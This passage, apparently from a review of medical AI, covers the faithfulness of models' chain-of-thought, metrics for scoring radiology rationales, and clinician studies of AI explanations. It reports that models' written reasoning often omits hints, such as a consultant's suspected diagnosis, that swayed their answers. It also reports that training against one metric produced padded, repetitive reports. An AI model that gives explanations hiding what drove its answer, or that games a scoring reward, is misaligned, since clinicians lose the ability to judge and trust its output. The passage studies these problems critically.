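Much of the experimental evidence against chains of thought comes from tests that use hints like those Afolabi and colleagues used. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text omits most of what happened inside the network. Even if the text leaves out a hint that affected the answer, the rest may still describe steps that the model used.

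They tested this with general-knowledge questions and hints such as a professor's opinion. For reasoning that did not mention the hint, they asked whether it nevertheless carried the hint's influence to the answer. Let $x$ be the original question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

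$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose a note says that a consultant suspects a blood clot in the lung. Without the note, the model gives this diagnosis a probability of 0.10. Adding the note but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without it raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the note but using the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it gives 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. Most of the consultant's influence passes through the reasoning, even if that reasoning discusses only breathlessness and a swollen leg.

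Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects for the professor's hint in all three of the small models they tested first, and in most of their tests with two larger ones. With 16 samples of reasoning per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for one small model but below 50 per cent for the other two. The small models mostly did not mention hints in the question's formatting, however many samples were taken. The program that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was unreliable, but the results of their other faithfulness tests held up when they kept only texts without any of the hint's words.

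This is a good reply to the claim that reasoning which omits a hint must be made up after the fact. It is less reassuring for a doctor, who reads one text, not 16. In the blood clot example, the reasoning contributes to the answer, but the doctor would still take the swollen leg as the model's independent evidence, when the consultant's suspicion had led the model to emphasise it. The text doesn't mention this influence, so the doctor can't tell how much weight to give the model's opinion. Barez and colleagues also ask only for the critical factors, not a complete record of the computation, and a colleague's guess that changes the diagnosis is surely one of those factors.

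Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the problem is too hard to solve without it, because the answer then depends on intermediate results the model has to write out. Many exam questions may be too easy to require written reasoning, since they supply all the relevant facts and a short list of answers. A long hospital record with conflicting results might require more of it, but a model could still omit whatever biased its answer.

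### Results from older models

Most of these results come from superseded models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the three that Afolabi and colleagues tested, and Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024. The open models in the audit are also small, and most have 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Comparisons across model generations show no simple trend. In experiments from 2023 that Barez and colleagues describe, placing the correct answer in the same position in every example reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 points. The 2025 models ignored a similar pattern but followed explicit wrong hints most of the time. Better models will probably use several redundant clues to answer more exam questions correctly, so removing one clue would change even fewer answers. That would lower their scores on the redaction test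 without making their explanations less faithful.

A hospital can test the model it uses by running it on real referral notes, then changing only the suspected diagnosis and running it again. If the model's conclusion changes to match the suspected diagnosis while its reasoning cites only the patient's symptoms, doctors should not treat its answer as a second opinion.

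## Scoring the medical soundness of a written rationale

Experts need a lot of time to check every sentence in a rationale for medical soundness, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. Many of these scores compare the generated text with one written by a radiologist.

### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarisation, measure how many words or short phrases two texts share. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. If this series has $L$ words, the generated text $n$ and the radiologist's text $m$, the score in its balanced form is

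$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no pleural effusion".

| Generated sentence | $L$ | $P$ | $R$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is pleural effusion. | 4 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.89 |
| Both pleural spaces are clear. | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.20 |

The sentence that contradicts the radiologist scores higher (0.89) than the one that agrees (0.20). As *RadSight* (2026) points out, such scores give every word equal weight, so "no" counts no more than "there". They also penalise synonyms, such as "heart enlargement" for "cardiomegaly".

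BERTScore compares learned vectors instead of words, which helps with synonyms but not necessarily with contradictions. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) reports that in a sample of sentence pairs with a BERTScore of at least 0.5, a third carried the label "contradiction". One of the paper's rules for detecting contradictions covers pairs like "There are also small bilateral pleural effusions" and "No pleural effusions".

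*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) reports how well BLEU agrees with experts' counts of the errors in a report. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.14 on one dataset and −0.02 on another, so BLEU ranked the reports in the second dataset no better than chance.

### Comparing findings

RadGraph F1 compares the findings in two reports instead of their words. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* explains the calculation. A program called RadGraph turns each report into a graph, with clinical entities as nodes and the relations between them as links. The metric computes one F1 score for nodes that match in text and type and another for matching links, then averages the two.

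In RadGraph, the type of a finding includes whether it is present or absent. "No pleural effusion" and "pleural effusion" both contain the node "pleural", but their "effusion" nodes differ in type. One of the two nodes matches, so the node F1 is 0.5. The link between the nodes doesn't match because one of its ends differs, so the link F1 is 0. The average is 0.25, far below the 0.89 from ROUGE-L. The RadGraph score is above zero because both sentences mention the same part of the body.

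The extraction program also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives its F1 as roughly 0.73 to 0.82 and concludes that even a perfectly faithful report could not score close to 1. This limit applies only to reports worded differently from the reference, since a verbatim copy would produce the same graph, mistakes included. Published systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49.

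*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses contradictions more directly. A language model rewrites both reports as single-finding sentences, and the matching rules forbid pairing sentences that contradict each other, so "no effusion" and "effusion" earn no credit. In a test with 599 sets of rewrites, the version with the same meaning scored higher than the one with the opposite meaning 597 times. The developers, most of whom work for the company JD Health, designed this test themselves and used artificial errors.

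RadSEM covers only the findings section of a report. Yang and colleagues left out the impression, where the radiologist draws conclusions, because these may depend on the patient's history as well as the image. That suits a test of how well a model reads a film, but a rationale links a finding to a conclusion. A score of this kind can show that the consolidation is correct, but not whether it supports the diagnosis of pneumonia.

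### Language models as judges

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters to list the errors in a generated report. It learned from GPT-4's assessments of 100,000 pairs of reports. The model sorts errors into six types, such as a false finding, a missed finding or a wrong location, and separates significant errors, which could change a clinical decision, from insignificant ones. With $M$ matched findings and $E$ significant errors, the score is

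$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M+E}$$

and it is 0 if nothing matches. A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8.

The formula lets correct but unimportant statements make up for a dangerous error. A report that matches the radiologist on nine routine findings but misses a collapsed lung scores 0.9. Repetition can also raise the score. If a report with four correct findings and one error states each correct finding twice, and the judge counts the repeats, its score rises from 4/5 to 8/9. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that training with GREEN as the reward produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. Counting repeats may explain this result.

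Ostmeier and colleagues tested their score on ReXVal, a public dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 chest X-ray reports. The table shows how closely each measure agreed with the radiologists' total counts.

| Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| Number of errors listed by the GREEN model | 0.79 |
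| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these values. Its text gives 0.47 for RadGraph F1 and a range of 0.48 to 0.64 for agreement between radiologists, so it is unclear how close GREEN comes to the radiologists. The plain error count agrees with them better than the GREEN score does, partly as expected, because the radiologists also produced plain counts.

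In another test, two radiologists chose the better of two reports for each of 100 X-rays. Where they agreed, GREEN scored the same report higher in 62 per cent of cases. The margin of error runs from 49 to 75 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

ReXVal is also unusual because its 200 reports are real ones from other patients, which automatic metrics selected for their similarity to the correct report. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation on this dataset does not establish that a metric is clinically reliable. Results on another dataset support this. Corbière and colleagues used 624 reports written by three AI models, and their own metric had a $\tau$ of 0.52, more than twice that of the best earlier metric in their comparison.

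Their metric, RadMatch, uses a language model to extract every finding from both reports, match the findings and grade each difference by clinical urgency. It stores each decision, so a radiologist can look up why a report lost a point. Its developers work mainly for Raidium, the company behind it, but they had three radiologists check 1,091 of its decisions. The radiologists confirmed 98.5 per cent of the matches but accepted only 75 of the 100 judgements about which errors were significant.

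Radiologists also disagree about whether an error is significant. On CT reports, their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. No judge can therefore agree closely with all of them on significance, which matters most to a patient.

Corbière and colleagues compared AI-written reports with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the AI's reports contained significantly more serious errors than the template. One model reported a previous hysterectomy in 86 per cent of the scans in which radiologists had described a prostate. These sentences were fluent and used the right vocabulary.

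All these scores use the radiologist's report as the ground truth, so they count it as an error when the AI reports a real abnormality that the radiologist left out. *RadRef* (2026) proposes a score that doesn't need a radiologist's report. It estimates the probability of each finding from the image, and counts a finding asserted in the text as false if its estimated probability is below one quarter. The radiologist's omissions therefore don't affect the score, but the estimates can also be wrong.

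### A high score without a check of the answer

*MedXplain-VQA* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that answers questions about tissue images and a new way to score its explanations. The vision-language model BLIP-2 produces a short answer, and Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from the model. Google's Gemini 1.5 models then rephrase the question and write an explanation from the image, the heatmap, the short answer and six steps of reasoning.

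The score has five parts. The table compares the basic system with the best version, which includes the heatmap and the reasoning steps, and shows how much each part contributed to the difference.

| Part | Weight | Basic system | Best version | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | 0.25 | 0.386 | 0.435 | +0.012 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.802 | 0.892 | +0.022 |
| Clinical structure | 0.20 | 0.403 | 0.370 | −0.007 |
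| Attention quality | 0.15 | none | 0.959 | +0.144 |
| Reasoning confidence | 0.15 | none | 0.890 | +0.134 |

The total rose from 0.378 to 0.683, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a substantial improvement. About nine tenths of the increase comes from the last two parts, the heatmap and the reasoning steps. The basic system has neither, so it gets zero for both, and any system that adds them will gain points. The two versions score almost the same on the parts that concern the text itself.

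None of the score's five parts compares the system's answer with the correct one. If the image shows harmless tissue and the explanation describes "infiltrating glands with marked nuclear atypia, consistent with adenocarcinoma", the terminology and structure are excellent even though the diagnosis is wrong. Reasoning confidence is the system's own estimate, so a confident mistake raises the score.

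The score can't establish faithfulness either. The heatmap comes from BLIP-2 and the explanation from Gemini, so even a map that perfectly showed the regions BLIP-2 used would not show what Gemini based its sentences on. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no physicians assessed the explanations and that the weights have not been tested with practising doctors. Until someone does both, the total mainly measures how many kinds of explanation a system provides and how medical its text sounds.

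### Expert review of correct answers

In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 with vision 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experts reviewed its description of the image, its medical knowledge and its reasoning. It chose the correct answer 81.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than physicians. But its rationale was flawed in 35.5 per cent of those correct answers, and it misinterpreted the image in 27.2 per cent of them. The patient's history and the list of options can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question, so a model can choose correctly even when its rationale is flawed.

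That model is now several generations old. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) surveys tests of newer ones. In one, Rao and colleagues presented 29 standard cases in stages to 21 models. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possible diagnoses early on, and they tended to settle on one too soon. On MedR-Bench, a collection of 1,453 cases, models wrote mostly accurate reasoning steps but left out critical ones.

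Ismail and colleagues asked clinicians to write 184 criteria for five difficult scenarios and to weight each one by importance. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32.4 to 41.7 per cent of those most important for safety.

None of these results gives the share of correct answers with a flawed rationale, so they don't show whether the 35.5 per cent figure has improved. They suggest that reviewers should look for omissions as well as false statements. Omissions are harder to notice because a reviewer needs to know what the text should have contained.

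### Rubrics for clinical reasoning

A rubric lists the qualities a rater should look for and describes what earns each score. Medical schools already use rubrics to assess students. One rubric, IDEA, rates how well a student's admission note summarises the case, lists possible diagnoses and explains the choice between them. Jiang and colleagues report that its reliability between raters was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means that scores vary only because the notes differ. A revised version reached 0.84.

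A rubric for students is based on the assumption that their written reasons are a meaningful account of their thinking, which a developer can't assume about a language model. The survey therefore divides clinical reasoning into six provisional dimensions, including faithfulness, and finds no instrument that covers all six.

| Dimension | Example of an existing test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
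| Summarising the patient's problem | Revised IDEA | Made for notes by human trainees |
| Combining records from different dates | TIMER-Eval | Whether a later record replaces an earlier one |
| Changing the conclusion when a decisive fact changes | MamaBench, with 217 pairs of cases | Anything beyond maternal and child health |
| Weighing diagnoses and planning care | MedR-Bench | Whether the stated steps led to the answer |
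| Matching confidence to the evidence | A benchmark by Du and colleagues | Uncertainty that changes as records accumulate |
| Faithfulness | The redaction test by Afolabi and colleagues | Free-text answers and long records |

In Du and colleagues' test on 1,200 clinical documents, models kept the original level of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. They would, for example, turn a "possible" finding into a definite one. In a rationale, that change is medically unsound even if the finding itself is correct.

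Reports of agreement between raters need some care, because raters who approve of nearly everything will agree often by chance. Suppose two raters each call 90 per cent of rationales sound, without regard to their content. They will agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters actually agree on 88 per cent, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.33. The survey cites an audit of 21 language-model judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. It recommends reporting the corrected figure whenever a language model does the scoring.

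The same researchers, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), have drafted their own rubric in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*. It has seven domains, normally scored from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Before anyone reads the model's answers, clinicians write a key for each case listing the findings, alternatives and actions that matter. Raters must judge a list of possible diagnoses by the information available at that point in the case, not by the eventual diagnosis.

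Suppose a model writes "Fever, cough and a raised white cell count suggest pneumonia" about the 67-year-old woman with a cough, although she has had no blood test. The diagnosis is right and the argument is standard medicine, but the blood result is invented. In the rubric, the description of a score of 2 for factual accuracy includes plausible fabrications, so the sentence would score poorly on that criterion.

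Safety gets a separate warning flag because an average can hide a serious error. An answer that scores 5 in six domains and 1 in safety averages 4.4, even if it recommends a drug that could kill the patient. Scores in other domains cannot cancel the flag.

Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested the rubric's validity, clinical usefulness or reliability, including how well raters agree. They expect raters to need training, and note that an older rubric for human trainees achieved only fair to good reliability even with trained examiners. Language models might eventually do some of the scoring. In one study they cite, a model that received an expert's reasoning for comparison gave scores that correlated with experts' ratings at 0.68 to 0.87. But a correlation can be high even if one rater consistently gives higher scores, so this doesn't show that the model and the experts would give the same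 score.

### Checking cited sources

Some language models cite web pages for their medical statements, so a reader can check whether the pages support them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this check with a program, SourceCheckup. It splits an answer into single statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model decide whether any of them supports each statement. Across seven models, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30 per cent of its individual statements still lacked support.

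The measure for whole answers is strict, since an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported statement. A statement may also be true without support, or false despite it if the source is wrong or out of date.

Checks like this one also cover only what an answer contains. A rationale for pneumonia passes if it cites a good source for every sentence, even if it never mentions that a tumour could cause the same shadow. In newer work described in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues (2026) also measure how many of the necessary facts an answer includes, weighting each by importance. Current models did markedly better on the accuracy of their statements than on this measure of completeness.

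A source can support general medical knowledge but not facts about a patient. A textbook can confirm that consolidation is a sign of pneumonia, but only the film can show whether this woman has it. A complete check of the rationale would need both.

### One rationale from two models

Suppose two models receive the woman's film and a referral note in which her doctor suspects pneumonia. Both write "Consolidation in the right lower lobe, with fever and cough, suggests pneumonia". One model relied on the film, and the other repeated the doctor's suspicion.

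Every method in this section that assesses the text will give the two rationales the same score, because their wording is identical and so are the radiologist's report, the image, the rubric and any cited source. None of this depends on how each model reached its answer, so more experienced raters or a better judge would not help. Jiang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can't be part of a score for correctness or completeness. Deleting the doctor's suspicion from the note might show that the second model relied on it, but the model's original sentence would still deserve full marks for medical soundness.

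## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even a faithful, medically sound explanation is useful to a clinician only if it leads to better decisions. Many studies never test whether it does, or change so much else at the same time that nobody can isolate the explanation's effect.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

In *CheXaid* (2020), 13 clinicians looked for tuberculosis on 114 chest X-rays, half of them with an AI assistant and half without. The assistant showed the estimated probability of tuberculosis and a heatmap. This comparison can show whether the two together help clinicians, but not whether the heatmap helps more than the probability alone.

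Separating the effect of an explanation on clinicians' decisions from the effect of the AI's output takes three conditions: no AI, the output alone, and the output with an explanation. The effect of the output is the change in decisions between the first and second conditions, and the effect of the explanation is the change between the second and third.

Some of the AI's outputs also have to be wrong. Suppose that clinicians accept or reject a yes-or-no diagnosis from an AI that is right in a share $p$ of cases. If the explanation raises their acceptance of correct outputs by $a$ and of wrong outputs by $b$, their accuracy changes by

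$$\Delta = p\,a - (1-p)\,b$$

A good explanation makes $a$ positive and $b$ negative, because it helps clinicians tell the AI's correct outputs from its mistakes. An explanation that is merely persuasive raises both. If it raises both by 10 points, the result depends entirely on how good the AI is:

| AI accuracy | Change in clinicians' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | +10 |
| 90% | +8 |
| 70% | +4 |
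| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −4 |

In a study where the AI is always right, an explanation that is persuasive but uninformative appears to help clinicians. Even when the AI is right only 70 per cent of the time, such an explanation raises overall accuracy while leading clinicians to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

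Researchers can also make the explanation wrong on purpose. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), clinicians chose insulin doses without AI, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with the dose and a list of how much each factor had contributed to it. In a further test on ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the factors without telling the clinicians. A clinician who finds the shuffled list as convincing as the real one is responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

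### Why ratings of trust are not enough

It is much easier to ask clinicians how far they trust or understand an AI than to measure how it affects their decisions, but more trust is a benefit only when it is warranted. In the 2024 melanoma study, named features raised clinicians' trust without significantly improving their accuracy. Ratings of understanding are unreliable too. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of six types of AI output with 27 ophthalmologists, who often overestimated their understanding.

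In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues compared what doctors said about explanations with where they looked. Nineteen intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin with sepsis in a simulation suite. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some of them unsafe. Each recommendation appeared with four explanations, including similar training examples and the importance of each input.

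Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something), compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. One would expect a clearer increase if doctors used explanations to catch bad advice.

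Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to rule out a real difference, and an increase from 75 to 94 would be worthwhile. Fixations are also an imperfect measure, since a doctor can take in a short bar chart at a glance. But the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. A survey alone would have made the explanations seem much more important to their decisions than the recordings suggest.

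*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), another simulation study, also found that physicians paid more attention to advice when it was unsafe, but no more attention to the explanations. They stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but not every time, and a colleague at the bedside could persuade a minority of them to follow unsafe advice. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) makes a similar case for eye tracking in chest X-ray reading, because ratings and final decisions can't show whether a user went back to the film to check the AI's evidence.

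### Fifty-one studies of explanations for medical images

In May 2026, Ud Din and colleagues published the broadest review of this research. They searched five databases for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations from medical-imaging AI, and 51 of 5,687 papers qualified. They excluded another 90 after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

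Most of the 51 studies were small. The median was 10 participants, and the total was 861. That total includes 118 from the GANterfactual study, nearly all laypeople, so the number of clinicians is closer to 750. Thirty-seven studies tested attribution methods, which include heatmaps and SHAP scores. Only eleven used examples, such as similar cases or counterfactual images.

The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These figures and the review's counts of study designs both add up to 52, so the reviewers may have counted one study twice. They also rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however well designed it was. The ratings therefore partly reflect study size, but only about 15% of the studies were large and sound enough to be rated low-risk.

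The next table gives the direction of the results in studies that measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate what explanations achieve. One is from a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent without AI to 88.5 per cent with AI plus a heatmap, but most of that gain came from the AI's prediction. The count probably includes other studies of this kind, since the reviewers accepted either no AI or AI without an explanation as the baseline.

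Only six studies tested safety explicitly, for instance by including wrong predictions on purpose. In one of them, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, although some of its predictions were deliberately wrong. The format of the explanation made no difference.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to make a total of 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left this study out of their 51 because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Handmade explanations can't show how well a particular heatmap method works, but they are a fair test of whether radiologists use such displays to catch errors.

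### Heatmaps for neurosurgeons, emergency physicians and breast imaging

According to Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons in a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a heatmap.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

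The prediction produced a significant improvement, but the heatmap did not. If every surgeon graded every scan, each condition had 875 readings, and the net gain in correct readings was about 45 with the prediction and about 7 with the heatmap.

Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31 per cent changed for the worse. A net gain of 7 would therefore mean that they changed only about 18 diagnoses in 875, 12 or 13 correctly and 5 or 6 wrongly. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it suggests that the heatmap seldom affected the diagnosis.

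The fixed order could bias this comparison in either direction. Surgeons saw the heatmap on their third look at the case, and the extra look alone might have corrected some errors. But they had also committed to a diagnosis twice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID‐19 pneumonia* (Carlile et al., 2020) describes the use of heatmaps in a working emergency department during the first wave of the pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. They treat this real-world finding as a warning about results from laboratory studies.

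The study doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its stated aim was to describe physicians' first experiences with the software, not to measure their accuracy with and without a heatmap. One of the researchers, Albert Hsiao, told ACEP Now that emergency doctors had found such an algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients, apparently in the same deployment. Both accounts can be true if the doctors found the software reassuring or used it for something other than the diagnosis. An emergency physician also has the patient's symptoms, oxygen level and test results, so even a good heatmap can have only a limited effect on a decision.

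In the breast-imaging study, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasing information about the AI's result. The simplest version showed the result without a detailed explanation. Later versions added confidence scores, maps of the tumour's location, and finally improved maps with confidence scores. Ud Din and colleagues report that as the explanations became more detailed, accuracy fell and clinicians found the explanations harder to understand.

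The clinicians' trust in the AI did not change significantly, so if the researchers had relied on a trust questionnaire alone, they would have concluded that the extra detail was harmless.

### Text, heatmaps or both

Kayser and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of heatmaps and written explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers wanted participants who knew enough to disagree with the AI but might still benefit from its help.

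Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. For each X-ray, they saw some patient information and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They then chose between "not present", "maybe present" and "definitely present".

The conditions came in random order. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The sentences came from a text generator trained on MIMIC-NLE, the collection of radiologists' explanations. To keep participants attentive, the researchers doubled the pay of the top fifth.

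They chose the cases so that the AI was right about 70 per cent of them, as judged by three radiologists. The radiologists' ratings of each explanation's correctness gave four types of case, depending on whether the rating was in the upper or lower half:

| AI suggestion | Better explanations | Worse explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

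An explanation can be largely correct even when the AI's suggestion is wrong. For example, a sentence may accurately describe a pale area at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. The accurate description then makes the wrong diagnosis more believable.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Differences appeared only when the researchers separated the cases by type. The table gives the main differences in percentage points of accuracy.

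| Cases | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Text against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong suggestion | Text against both | −7.3 |
| Correct suggestion, worse explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Correct suggestion, worse explanation | Text against both | +5.7 |
| Convincing or revealing | Both against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Convincing or revealing | Both against text | +7.1 |
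| Convincing or revealing | Both against heatmap | +4.5 |

Text alone raised people's agreement with the AI to 67.3 per cent, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. This helped when the AI's suggestion was correct but its explanation was poor, because people agreed anyway. But when a wrong suggestion came with one of the better explanations, text made people 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree than no explanation did.

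The formula from the start of this section shows how such an effect can disappear from the average. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, losing 6.2 points on wrong suggestions lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 × 6.2, or about 1.9 points. A gain of only 2.7 points on correct suggestions would cancel that loss, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the over-reliance.

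With heatmaps, by contrast, a poor explanation made participants suspicious, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. In the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heatmap than without any explanation. With both a heatmap and text, it was 3.9 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most useful format. It did best in the convincing and revealing cases, and this gain, unlike some of the other effects, remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But nobody in a hospital can select those cases, because that requires knowing whether the AI is right. Across all the cases a doctor would see, the combination had no significant advantage over no explanation.

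The result is more useful to developers, because it suggests that explanations should be better for good predictions than for bad ones. If a text generator writes equally fluent and well-supported sentences for right and wrong diagnoses, doctors lose a clue that could have helped them tell the two apart.

Participants' preferences did not match these results. They ranked text best on average and heatmaps worst, below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the AI was the same. Participants also took longer with explanations, averaging 36.0 seconds per film without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

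The study had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether the AI improved on participants' own judgement. It also took place online, where participants could lose a bonus for a mistake but no patient could be harmed.

### When the model is biased

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations could help clinicians catch model errors, as US guidance had suggested. They included the condition without AI. Some of their AI models were systematically biased rather than occasionally wrong, and this kind of error matters a great deal in hospitals.

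The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI and six with it, three using predictions from a standard model and three using predictions from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to receive image-based explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

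| Condition | Change from the baseline of 73.0% (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard AI raised it. Explanations recovered about 2.3 percentage points of the loss, but this effect was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit therefore remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

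With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with explanations than without. The intervals around the two gains overlap heavily (0.5 to 5.2 points without explanations, 2.0 to 6.9 with them), so this is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

Ud Din and colleagues say this field has no randomised controlled trials. Their review does not include the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues, although the Jabbour experiment alone had more than half as many participants as the review's 51 studies combined. Including the two experiments would have made the review's account of heatmaps somewhat more negative, because both contained many wrong predictions and neither found that heatmaps reliably protected clinicians from them.

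### Tools that combine several explanations

Hospital software often displays several explanations at once. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which predicts risk from a patient's records. AICare plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind the prediction with importance scores from attention weights, and adds a summary written by a large language model. Users can select any factor to see how it has changed, and can compare the patient with others.

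Sixteen clinicians at hospitals in China, including nurses and students, judged dialysis patients' risk of death or the risk of premature birth. Each assessed five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. AICare significantly reduced their perceived workload and raised their confidence in their answers.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. The researchers calculated it only for eight clinicians at one hospital, whose average rose from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent. With five cases per condition, that is half a case each, and the difference was far from significant ($p$ = 0.619). In numbers of correct assessments, the result was:

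| Group | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Three junior clinicians | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

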